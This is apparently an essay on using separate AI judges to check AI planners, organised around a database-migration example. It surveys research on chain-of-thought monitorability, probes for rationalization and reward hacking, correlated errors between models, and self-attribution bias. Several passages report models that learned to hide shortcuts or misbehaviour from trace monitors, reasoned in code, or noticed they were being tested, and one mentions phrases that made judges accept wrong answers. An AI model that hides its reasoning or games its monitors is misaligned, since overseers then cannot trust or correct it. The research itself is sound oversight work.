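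Checking a stated flaw is easier than finding one, so this need not lead to an endless chain of judges. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues used the method to label new proofs without human experts. Several verifiers analysed each proof, and meta-verifiers decided by majority vote whether each reported flaw was real. Experts who spot-checked the labels largely agreed with them.

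A meta-verifier of this kind can examine only what the judge reports. If the verifiers all overlooked a flaw, the procedure labelled the proof correct. A judge may also report no flaw because something in the answer misled it. *Checking the Checkers* cites experiments in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase made some models accept wrong answers. Llama-3-70B accepted them 81% of the time on average and OpenAI's o1 6% of the time.

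To measure how many flaws a judge misses, someone has to know where they are. McAleese and colleagues' contractors knew because they had inserted the bugs themselves. A company could likewise remove a table from a test backup and check whether the judge notices. It would also have to give the judge complete backups, because a judge that objected to everything would pass the first test. Even then, the company would learn only how well the judge finds the kinds of flaw its engineers thought to plant. McAleese and colleagues note that their inserted bugs were quite different from the mistakes language models make on their own.

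## Why a machine's plan can be inspected when a person's cannot

Being able to repeat a test under the same conditions is one of several advantages a judge has over anyone inspecting a person's plan. A company can secretly remove a table from a test backup and give its planner the same test a hundred times. An engineer who failed the test once would remember it and check the table names every time afterwards. The planner starts each run from the same state and has no memory of earlier runs unless somebody stores a record for it.

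| What the judge can do | Database case | Nearest equivalent for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reasoning trace | Finds the step from "the job logged success" to "a full copy exists" | Ask the engineer to think aloud, or to explain afterwards |
| Measure internal activity | Tests whether the planner had settled on deletion before it began to reason | A brain scan, which is far too coarse for this |
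| Rerun the planner with one fact changed | Blanks out the log entry and sees whether the planner still deletes the database | Ask another engineer, because the first remembers the original question |
| Copy the planner | Has 20 copies plan the migration separately | None |
| Test the plan in a simulation | Runs the four steps on simulated servers, with a table missing from the backup | A drill, if the engineer has written the plan down |
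| Do all this for every plan | Checks each migration, however small | A review of the few largest projects |

The rerun can show that an argument in the trace played no part in the decision. Suppose the planner's trace includes the argument that deleting the original database is safe because the backup job succeeded. The judge runs the planner 20 times with the real log and 20 times with the backup's status left blank. It needs that many runs because a language model's output is partly random, so a single pair of plans could differ by chance. If 19 of the first 20 plans delete the database straight away, and so do 18 of the second 20, the planner would have deleted it almost regardless of the log. If only 3 of the second 20 do, the plan depends on the log entry. The judge then still has to open the backup file, because the rerun can't show whether the backup worked.

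### What people can report about their own reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gathered the classic evidence on this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid in a row. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their choice, and instead offer a plausible theory of why somebody would choose that way, much as an outsider would.

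Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon narrowed this conclusion in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people report what they are attending to fairly accurately if they think aloud while they work, and less accurately if they explain themselves later. A reasoning trace is closer to thinking aloud, so there is some reason to expect it to be more accurate than an engineer's account the next morning.

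An engineer may also notice a doubt and keep it private. If the manager has promised the new server by Monday, objecting loses the engineer goodwill whether or not the backup is complete. In *Which biases are most important to overcome*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a former researcher on how cognitive biases arise in the brain agrees with Byrnes that people avoid unwelcome evidence because looking at it is unpleasant, and adds a social motive. If a belief doesn't affect a person's daily life, sharing the neighbours' view may serve them better than the truth, because it avoids arguments and keeps the neighbours willing to help. The only remedy the researcher knows is learning to enjoy being wrong.

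People are much more critical of their own arguments when they don't recognise them. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) had participants solve simple reasoning problems, write an argument for each answer, and then assess answers and arguments that supposedly came from other people. For one problem, the experimenters secretly presented the participant's own argument as somebody else's. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written minutes earlier. They did so more often when their original answer was wrong, so they weren't just being contrary. These figures exclude the people who noticed, who may have been more attached to their arguments.

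These participants could already find the flaws, and changing the author was enough to make them look. A developer can change the apparent author of a machine's plan by deleting a line of text. But this may help less with models than with people, since the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested also gave overly high forecasts for patches written by a different model.

### What organisations do instead

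Some organisations hold a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before work starts, the leader tells the team that the project has failed. Everyone privately writes down possible reasons, and then they take turns reading them out. For the migration, the leader might say that it is Monday morning and the invoices are gone. Someone who doubts the backup can mention it without seeming disloyal, because the team has been asked to find reasons for failure. Klein drew on a 1989 experiment in which people gave more reasons for an event when they imagined it had definitely happened.

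Red teams are likewise free to object because objecting is their job. Journals often keep peer reviewers anonymous so that they can criticise a paper without making an enemy of its author. Reviewers still miss many errors. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*, who found about three per paper on average.

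These procedures make it easier for people to voice doubts, but they depend on what people notice and are willing to write down. They also take several people's time, so teams will rarely use them for a routine database job.

Much of the difference between people's plans and machines' plans is therefore in how much work they take to check. A validator or a simulator can test an engineer's written plan just as well as a planner's. Companies seldom do this because engineers leave many assumptions unwritten and checking takes so long. In the earlier example, checking 1,000 plans took 333 hours of an engineer's time.

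A judge can restore a machine planner to the same starting state, change one word and run it again, which is impossible with a human planner. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, because identical stockings should have been equally popular. They couldn't tell which shoppers would have chosen differently if the stockings had been rearranged, because nobody can copy a person or make them choose again without any memory of the first choice.

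Measuring internal activity falls somewhere in between. A developer can record every number that a model computes, whereas a brain scanner picks up the combined activity of many thousands of cells. Better instruments may narrow that gap, although employees could still refuse to be scanned. Access to a machine's records can be restricted too, because the company that runs a planner is often not the one that built it, and some developers don't let customers read the full trace, let alone the internal activity. The judge may then have little more than the plan to work from, as it would with a human engineer.

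### Writing the check into the machine

Developers can also make a machine look for contrary evidence on a schedule. If a planner has looked mainly for evidence that supports its plan, somebody has to look for the evidence it missed. Lowering confidence in its conclusion afterwards is a poor correction, because nobody knows how far the search was skewed.

A developer can write a script that forces an agent to do this. When the planner is about to rely on a belief, the script makes a separate model call to ask how much depends on it. If a lot does, the planner has to search for evidence against the belief before it can continue. In the database case, the script would stop the planner at "a full copy exists", because the deletion depends on that belief. The list of tables in the backup file is an obvious place to look for evidence against it.

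A person could pin up a reminder to spend ten minutes on the counterevidence. But they have to care enough to keep following it, and often they don't, because those ten minutes seldom benefit them and agreeing with friends and colleagues often does. A machine doesn't need this motivation, because a script runs the check. The check uses extra computation, so a developer would probably reserve it for important decisions.

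Critics reply that developers will presumably train the whole system with the script in place. Training will then work against the check if it lowers the rewarded score, and if the check raises the score, training should have produced the habit of checking without a script. Defenders of the idea answer that training a whole system on long tasks is expensive, so developers may train its parts separately. They also expect the check to lower the score only slightly, because it would run only when the task depends on a correct answer.

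Both sides assume that the score measures what the company wants. If training rewards the agent before anyone discovers the missing invoices, the check takes time and adds no reward, so the planner can learn to get past it with a sentence such as "no contrary evidence found". For the same reason, training might never produce a check on its own, even if one would be very useful to the company. Giving the check to a separately trained judge removes the direct pressure on it, though the planner may still learn what the judge will accept.

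### What a trace leaves out

Some of the computation behind a model's answer does not appear in its reasoning trace. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much one model can learn by reading another's reasoning trace, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations introduce a change, such as a hint at the answer, and test whether the reader can tell from the trace that it affected the model. Others use problems with so few possible solutions that the model must have taken certain steps, and test whether the reader can identify those steps. A third group tests whether the reader can predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

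The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores the reader by multiplying two rates:

score = share of real cases it detects × share of innocent cases it clears

A reader that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of the cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common the problem is. Of the two judges compared earlier, the one that catches 90% of flawed plans and objects to 30% of sound ones scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The other, which catches 60% and objects to 5%, scores 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, even though its objections are right more than twice as often when a tenth of the plans are flawed. A company that chose its judge by this score could get more false alarms than it can handle.

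In almost every setting, reading the model's reasoning trace worked much better than reading only its actions and final answers. Longer traces were more revealing, so OpenAI suggests a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model reaches similar results and is easier to monitor, but uses more computation. Readers also did better when they had more time to think, and improved faster if they could see the trace. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not make the traces noticeably less informative.

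The traces did much worse in one test, revealing very little about whether a model was trying to please the user. A planner that has picked up on a manager's wish to see the old server gone may never mention that wish, so a judge could miss its influence on the plan.

Questioning the planner afterwards can help. OpenAI's researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint, while the models could still see their original trace. The reader learned more from the new reasoning this produced than from the answers alone, though OpenAI describes these results as preliminary. In the database case, a judge could ask whether anything other than the log had influenced the decision to delete, and then read the planner's reasoning behind its reply.

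OpenAI says traces are informative partly because its training does not punish a model for what it writes in them, which the company compares to a person's freedom to think without being punished for it. Training also favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer, so the useful steps tend to appear in the text. Penalising a planner for what its trace contains can therefore make the trace less useful to a judge.

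In tests with planted changes, a model's answer may also change by chance rather than because of the planted change. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's datasets and a filter that makes estimates from these tests less sensitive to noisy cases.

A planner could also shape its trace on purpose. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often noted in the trace that they were failing, but kept failing. Telling them that somebody was monitoring the trace raised compliance only slightly. In one small model, reinforcement learning reduced compliance by more than a factor of ten. However,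 following such instructions is only a proxy for hiding a motive, and a model might be better or worse at hiding one.

Later results are less reassuring. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two signs that a model's trace may be hard to monitor in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*: how well the model solves problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well it can control its trace. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training were also better at reasoning without a trace, and some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the trace, whereas in the earlier study reinforcement learning had reduced it. Pachocki and colleagues call both signs imperfect, but conclude that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more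 intelligent.

Recent models already fit this prediction. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A strong planner could work out the whole database migration internally and write a short trace that omits the weakest step.

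### Measuring internal activity

When the text leaves something out, a judge with access to the model can look at its internal activity. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested this in *Catching rationalization in the act*, using three small open models and a large set of multiple-choice questions. They asked each question once without a hint, then again with a hint toward each possible answer in turn. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an answer the model had apparently already given, or a tag in the question's formatting that marked the "correct" choice. Comparing the answers with and without the hint showed whether it had changed the model's choice.

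| Answer without the hint | Hinted answer | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Motivated: the model switched to the hinted answer |
| A | B | A | Resistant: the model ignored the hint |
| B | B | B | Aligned: the model would have chosen B anyway |

A reader of the trace has trouble telling motivated cases from aligned ones, because both traces end by arguing for B. Mirtaheri and Belkin kept only traces that did not openly mention the hint, then trained probes, small programs that predict the label from the numbers inside the model at a given moment. For comparison, they gave the full trace to GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, and told it how the hint had been planted.

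A probe applied before the model wrote any reasoning separated motivated from aligned cases about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading everything. A probe applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5 nano, clearly for two of the models and by a smaller margin for Llama 3.1 8B. Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested the early probe on a harder task, distinguishing motivated cases from all others, including resistant ones. It reached an AUC of 65% to 82%, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen other case. Guessing would give 50%.

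The hint also left traces inside the model. In one test with Qwen3 8B, a probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Midway through, its accuracy dropped almost to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to return to the hint when it answers, although the text never mentions it.

This resembles the stockings experiment, with the hint in place of the position in the row. The models' explanations were no better than the shoppers', but Mirtaheri and Belkin could ask each model the same question without the hint and see which individual answers the hint had changed. To remove most of the chance variation between runs, they had the models always choose the most probable next word.

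In the database case, the hint might be a manager's remark that the old server should be gone by morning. A judge could remove the remark and rerun the planner, but it would first have to suspect that the remark mattered. A probe needs only one run. So far, Mirtaheri and Belkin have shown that it works for planted hints in multiple-choice questions, and they say it still has to be tested on more general tasks and subtler influences. GPT-5 nano is also a weak model to compare the probe with. OpenAI found that larger models are generally better at reading traces, so a stronger reader might have closed some of the gap.

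Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for a different problem, in which an agent earns reward by cheating instead of doing the task. The company found a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating and says its probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

A probe can detect only what its developers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. One copy of the model turns a set of internal numbers into a written description, and a second copy reconstructs the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so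 the description has to carry much of the information in the numbers.

Such a translation, made as the planner reads the log, might mention a suspicion about the backup that never appears in the trace. But the training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main findings with independent methods. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the translations helped explain some unwanted behaviour. They also revealed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about ordinary use if the model can distinguish the two.

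Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and Google DeepMind's team had a similar aim. DeepMind's team gave this up for more practical work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Lindsey announced the same kind of change at Anthropic in December 2026. A complete explanation has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic uses it to monitor deployed models. Anthropic's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

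Even a perfect translation of the planner's internal activity would fail to expose many bad plans. If the planner mistakenly treats the backup as complete, its internal activity will match its trace, and a judge will find no hidden motive in either. The same is true if the planner has picked the most overrated of ten plans, or has exploited an error in its world model without detecting it. Inspecting the planner is most useful for catching reasoning that was made to fit a conclusion. For honest mistakes, the judge can at least use the trace to find which checks the planner skipped, then carry them out itself.

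### Plans that agents declare and then abandon

A judge that reads a plan in advance also assumes that the agent will follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using three models on four sets of tasks. Each agent wrote a plan and then worked through the task step by step. It could see the plan but was not forced to follow it. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out all the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

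On three of the sets, which covered simulated household tasks, web browsing and software repairs, agents kept to their plans in 22% to 45% of runs, except for Gemma 4 26B, which did so in 12% of its software repair runs. On the fourth, a different set of web tasks, agents kept to their plans in 42% to 68% of runs. Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. In the household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

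These figures are rough, because it is often unclear whether an action counts as a given step. When two people checked 100 of the household runs, they agreed only modestly more often than chance, and the program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Departing from a plan can be sensible, such as when the agent finds that the new server is full, but the judge approved the original plan, so a sensible change needs checking as much as a careless one. If the approved migration included a test of the backup and the agent skipped it, the approval would be worthless.

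Developers can take away an agent's choice of whether to follow its plan by having ordinary software hand it one step at a time. In one arrangement that Oota and colleagues tried, the software held the agent to a plan fixed in advance, so a judge could approve the same plan the agent would attempt. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task set, these agents succeeded at least as often as those that were free to depart from their plans. The clearest exception was DeepSeek-V4 on the fourth set, where success fell from 47% to 37%. More flexible arrangements usually did better still. In the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 48% of the time when it could ignore its plan, 56% with a fixed plan, and 92% when the software tried several plans and kept the best result. But that last method carries out the plans before choosing among them, so it is unsuitable when a plan could include an action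 like deleting a database.

Oota and colleagues also had a model rate the household plans from 0 to 3 for how well they suited the task. The ratings barely predicted which attempts would succeed. The correlation was never above 0.18, so they accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success. Most of the average ratings were above 2.4, so they varied little, and a stronger judge might do better. But the judge saw only the plan. It would probably have rated the four-step database plan highly too, since no one could tell from the plan's wording that the backup lacks a table.

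## When the judge shares the planner's errors

A judge that relies on the same backup log as the planner will approve the database plan, so its approval adds nothing. A judge helps only where its errors differ from the planner's, and the earlier example of ten equally good plans shows how much this matters.

### What a correlation costs

Each of the ten plans is worth 60 points, and the planner's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Because of the optimizer's curse, the plan with the highest score gets about 75. A judge then scores that plan. The judge's errors also average zero and have a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation with the planner's errors is r. An r of 0 means the two sets of errors are unrelated, and an r of 1 means they are identical.

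Let e be the planner's error on a plan and d the judge's. With normally distributed errors, the judge's error splits into a part that it shares with the planner and a part of its own:

d = r × e + √(1 − r²) × u

Here u has the same spread as e but is unrelated to it. The planner chose the plan for its high score, so e averages about 15 for that plan. The choice did not depend on u, which still averages zero. The judge's estimate is therefore too high by about 15r points on average.

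| Correlation r | Judge's estimate of the chosen plan | Average of both estimates | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 68 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 69 | 72 | 60 |
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 60 |

If the judge's errors are uncorrelated with the planner's (r = 0), the judge's estimate is right on average, and averaging the two estimates leaves half of the planner's 15-point overstatement. With r = 0.6, using the judge's estimate removes only 6 of the 15 points. Even an independent judge doesn't help if it scores all ten plans and the company takes the one it scores highest. The company then picks the plan that the judge overestimates most, and the judge's forecast for that plan is again about 15 points too high.

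A correlation across the ten plans also misses any mistake that raises every plan's score equally, such as trusting the backup log. If the judge trusts the log too, both systems will overrate every plan, even if their other errors are unrelated.

### Models that learned from similar data

A planner and a judge from different companies have often learned from much of the same public text. To test whether such models make the same mistakes, researchers give them questions with known answers. The models' overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because two accurate models agree most of the time by both being right.

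A measure called error consistency corrects for this. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Then

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a planner and a judge each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so c_exp is 82%. If they are actually both right on 87% and both wrong on 7%, c_obs is 94% and k is 0.67. Of every ten questions the planner gets wrong, this judge also gets seven wrong, whereas an independent judge with the same accuracy would get only one wrong.

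*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure in two ways. First, it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This suits a judge because if the planner expects a copy to take two hours and the judge expects four, the company has a reason to check, even if the true figure is nine. Second, it uses the probability each model gives to each answer, so two models that are nearly evenly split between the same two answers no longer count as disagreeing completely when they pick different ones.

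Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, against 51% for Llama). More accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more, which explains part of the pattern, but Goel and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and marks after controlling for accuracy.

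Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. All of this comes from multiple-choice questions, and they point out that they have shown a correlation, not a cause.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

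| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company matched more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are the same. According to Kim and colleagues' statistical model, two systems of average accuracy from different companies would match on 60% of their joint errors, and on about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

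Models from different companies are not necessarily different systems either. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A customer who used one as the planner and the other as the judge would have had nearly the same system in both roles.

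Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Models that have little else in common can choose the same tempting wrong option. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models look wrong when they give the same correct answer, which would raise the measured agreement most among those models.

A smaller test by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring the r in the ten-plan example. Twenty models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves. A model's error was the difference between its rating and the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. With r at 0.65 in the ten-plan example, the judge's estimate of the chosen plan would be 10 points too high. The true correlation is probably lower, because an unusually harsh human rating would make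 every model seem too generous at once.

These models are all at least a year and a half old, and rating a résumé differs from predicting whether a migration will work. But newer models still share some optimism, as Kaddour and colleagues found when two such models assessed each other's patches.

### Judging one's own work

The simplest way to build a judge is to ask the planner's own model a follow-up question, such as "How risky was that?" *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the answer. A chat model receives a conversation as turns labelled as the user's or its own. In one condition, the model rated an action that appeared in its own earlier turn or that it had just produced. In the other, it rated the same action when the user presented it in a new conversation.

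Ten models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, models wrote patches for real software problems and then rated them. When they did the rating in a new conversation, a working patch scored higher than a failed one in 99% of pairs. When they wrote and rated a patch in the same turn, this fell to 89%. Same-turn ratings were higher mainly for the patches that failed, which are the ones a judge has to catch.

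In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 could forward confidential documents to outsiders. In a new conversation, it sometimes rated the risk of such a disclosure at 9 or 10 out of 10, but at 0 when the disclosure was its own earlier action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. In another test, the models had written insecure code because researchers had planted instructions in the files. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve this code when the code was presented as the model's own.

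Telling the model "you wrote this" rather than "another model wrote this" typically changed the average rating of the code by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. So deleting the author's name from a plan would do little to reduce the bias. The bias depended on where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably reduce it.

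This makes the bias easy to miss in testing. A developer may test a judge on a fixed set of other models' patches and find almost no bias, then get much worse results when the judge reviews patches it wrote itself. Khullar and colleagues saw this gap in their code test, where the figure for other models' patches stayed at 99%. Their tasks were short and simple, so they don't know how large the effect is in long agent runs.

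### Reading the same evidence

Two systems with unrelated training can still make the same error if they rely on the same false report. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly one trusted statement can affect a judge. Three models each wrote step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions, for a total of 237. Physicists and AI models then looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead researcher settled disagreements. 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but contained a real error.

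Eight models, including one that had written a third of the solutions, then judged the solutions, first without the correct answer and later with it. The instructions warned them that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. Seeing the correct answer seemed to make them much better judges. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed) rose from 64% to 80%.

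Nearly all the improvement in finding flaws came from solutions with a wrong answer, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. A judge can flag these by comparing two answers, without reading the physics. Among the 24 flawed solutions with a correct answer, the share flagged fell by 8 points, but with so few cases, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. A program that only compared final answers would have reached a balanced accuracy of 89% while missing all 24.

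Missing those 24 errors would often have done little harm. Eight were either corrected within the solution or made while exploring an idea, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the answer. Only two solutions reached the correct answer through a faulty argument.

A second experiment is closer to the database case. Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the judges that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The judges flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a judge given no answer had found the exact faulty step. When told that the wrong answer was correct, the same judge passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

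The false answer misled the strongest judges too. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions without an answer but 19% with the false one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 84% to 27%. The judges also flagged sound solutions 58 percentage points more often when given a wrong answer than when given the right one. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

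In the database case, the log entry serves as the false confirmation. A judge that might have questioned the backup can stop doubting it after seeing the log. Trusting a reliable source is reasonable, as Yeadon and colleagues say, but the judge's approval then repeats the source's report without providing a second check. Trusted sources can be wrong, and of 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective.

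### Training the planner to pass

A planner and judge can start with unrelated errors and still end up sharing them, because the plans that get approved tend to be ones the judge overrates. Suppose a judge with r = 0 accepts any plan it scores above 70, and the planner may submit ten different plans, each worth 60. As with the planner's own scores, there is an 82% chance that at least one gets above 70 by luck. The first to pass will score about 75 on average, so the judge overrates it by about 15 points, just as the planner overrates its favourite.

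Training can build the judge's errors into the planner. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever came before a reward. If the judge's approval earns the reward, the planner learns features that make plans good, but also features that the judge overrates. It might learn to write "backup verified" beside a deletion step because plans with that phrase passed more often. This can happen without the planner intending to deceive the judge.

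Google found a related effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. During the run, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). A judge that searched the reasoning for such terms would have reported a large improvement.

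The model's behaviour had worsened. Features of its solutions that go with cheating became 26% more common, and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts increased in line with those features, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google analysed both runs retrospectively. The affected run was small and produced no released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other training. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

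Planned experiments support the same conclusion. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises several. It reports that penalising bad reasoning during reinforcement learning led to models that still cheated but wrote harmless-looking traces. Penalising particular strings of text led models to reason in code. In a third case, models learned to leave misbehaviour out of their traces after training only on documents that described a monitor. Developers may therefore have to keep descriptions of the judge, as well as its verdicts, out of the planner's training data.

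### Making the judge more independent

Choosing a judge from a different model family may help with habits specific to one developer, but it also means sending plans, and perhaps customers' data, to a second supplier. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the gain can be small when both models are strong. A company can instead look for a weaker judge with less similar errors, but it can easily give up too much accuracy. When Yeadon and colleagues' judges worked without answers, the best two had a balanced accuracy of 84% and 80%, while the other six had between 53% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

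The ten-plan example shows how much accuracy a judge can give up in exchange for independence. A judge with r = 0.6 has a root-mean-square error of 12.7 points on the chosen plan's value, counting both bias and random error. A fully independent judge does equally well if its errors have a standard deviation of 12.7 points, about a quarter more than the first judge's 10. It does worse if the standard deviation is 20.

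Moving the judgement to a fresh conversation removes much of the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, and they consider this fix relatively easy. It uses more computation, because the model has to process the plan again instead of reusing stored calculations. It also removes useful context unless the developer supplies it. But if the same model does the judging, it still has the same knowledge and blind spots, so it may rate the deletion more strictly and still accept the log.

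Giving the judge different evidence helps more with the database plan. Even a judge built on the planner's own model would find the missing table if it had to list the contents of the backup file before giving a verdict. The evidence has to come from a separate source. A status page that shows the backup succeeded doesn't help if it gets its information from the same log the planner used. Collecting separate evidence takes time and requires giving the judge access to the servers, which creates another system that an attacker could misuse. To keep the judge from settling on the planner's conclusion, a developer can have it record its own findings before it sees the log or the planner's reasoning, though this requires two passes instead of one.

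A checker that does not learn from data has the least in common with a language model. In *You've got it*, the blogger henryaj compares AI judges with the system that takes control of an F-16 fighter jet when a crash is imminent, and with a defibrillator that watches for abnormal heart rhythms. Each device watches for one kind of danger by different means than a pilot or cardiologist would use, whereas two copies of Claude apply the same standard of good work. A short program that compares table names is also a checker of this kind, and its result does not depend on how convincing the planner's argument is.

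Such programs take little compute, but somebody has to anticipate the failure and write the check. A bad migration is much harder to define than a crash, and comparing table names catches only one kind. If the planner's own model writes the program, it can repeat the planner's error, as when a model that mistakenly thinks the database has two tables may write a check for only those two.

Keeping the judge's verdicts out of training prevents the planner from learning directly what passes. It also removes a useful source of training data, since Shao and colleagues' proof-writing model learned to assess its own work from such verdicts. A developer could train against one judge and reserve another for plans that people will carry out. This works only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes, because a phrase that wrongly passes the first may also pass the second. Even without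 training, developers who test twenty versions of a planner and release the one that the reserved judge approves most often are selecting for that judge's errors.

A company can measure how independent the judge is from the planner by testing the judge on the planner's own past failures. In the earlier example with k = 0.67, the judge was right on 90% of all questions but corrected only 30% of the planner's errors, and a test on a general set of questions would have shown only the higher figure. The company needs a record of plans that the planner expected to succeed, including both failures and successes, with the evidence that was available before each plan was carried out. Collecting enough failures takes time, and each new version of the planner may fail in different ways.

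## What trials of separate judges have found

Researchers and companies have tried separate judges at three points: on a whole plan before execution, on a single action just before the agent takes it, and on finished work before anyone accepts it. Success at one point is weak evidence of success at the others, because the judge has different information at each. A judge of the whole database plan can flag a flaw before the backup job starts, but it has to predict what each step will do. A judge of single actions is given the exact command that would delete the database, but perhaps not the evidence behind it. A judge of finished work can test the result, but it comes too late to prevent the deletion.

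### GPT-4 as a critic of its own answers

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 could improve its answers by criticising them. They used three kinds of problem whose answers a program can check with certainty. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may have the same colour. The third kind, classical planning, included a block-stacking task (Blocksworld) and a version of it that disguises the actions with meaningless names such as "succumb" (Mystery Blocksworld).

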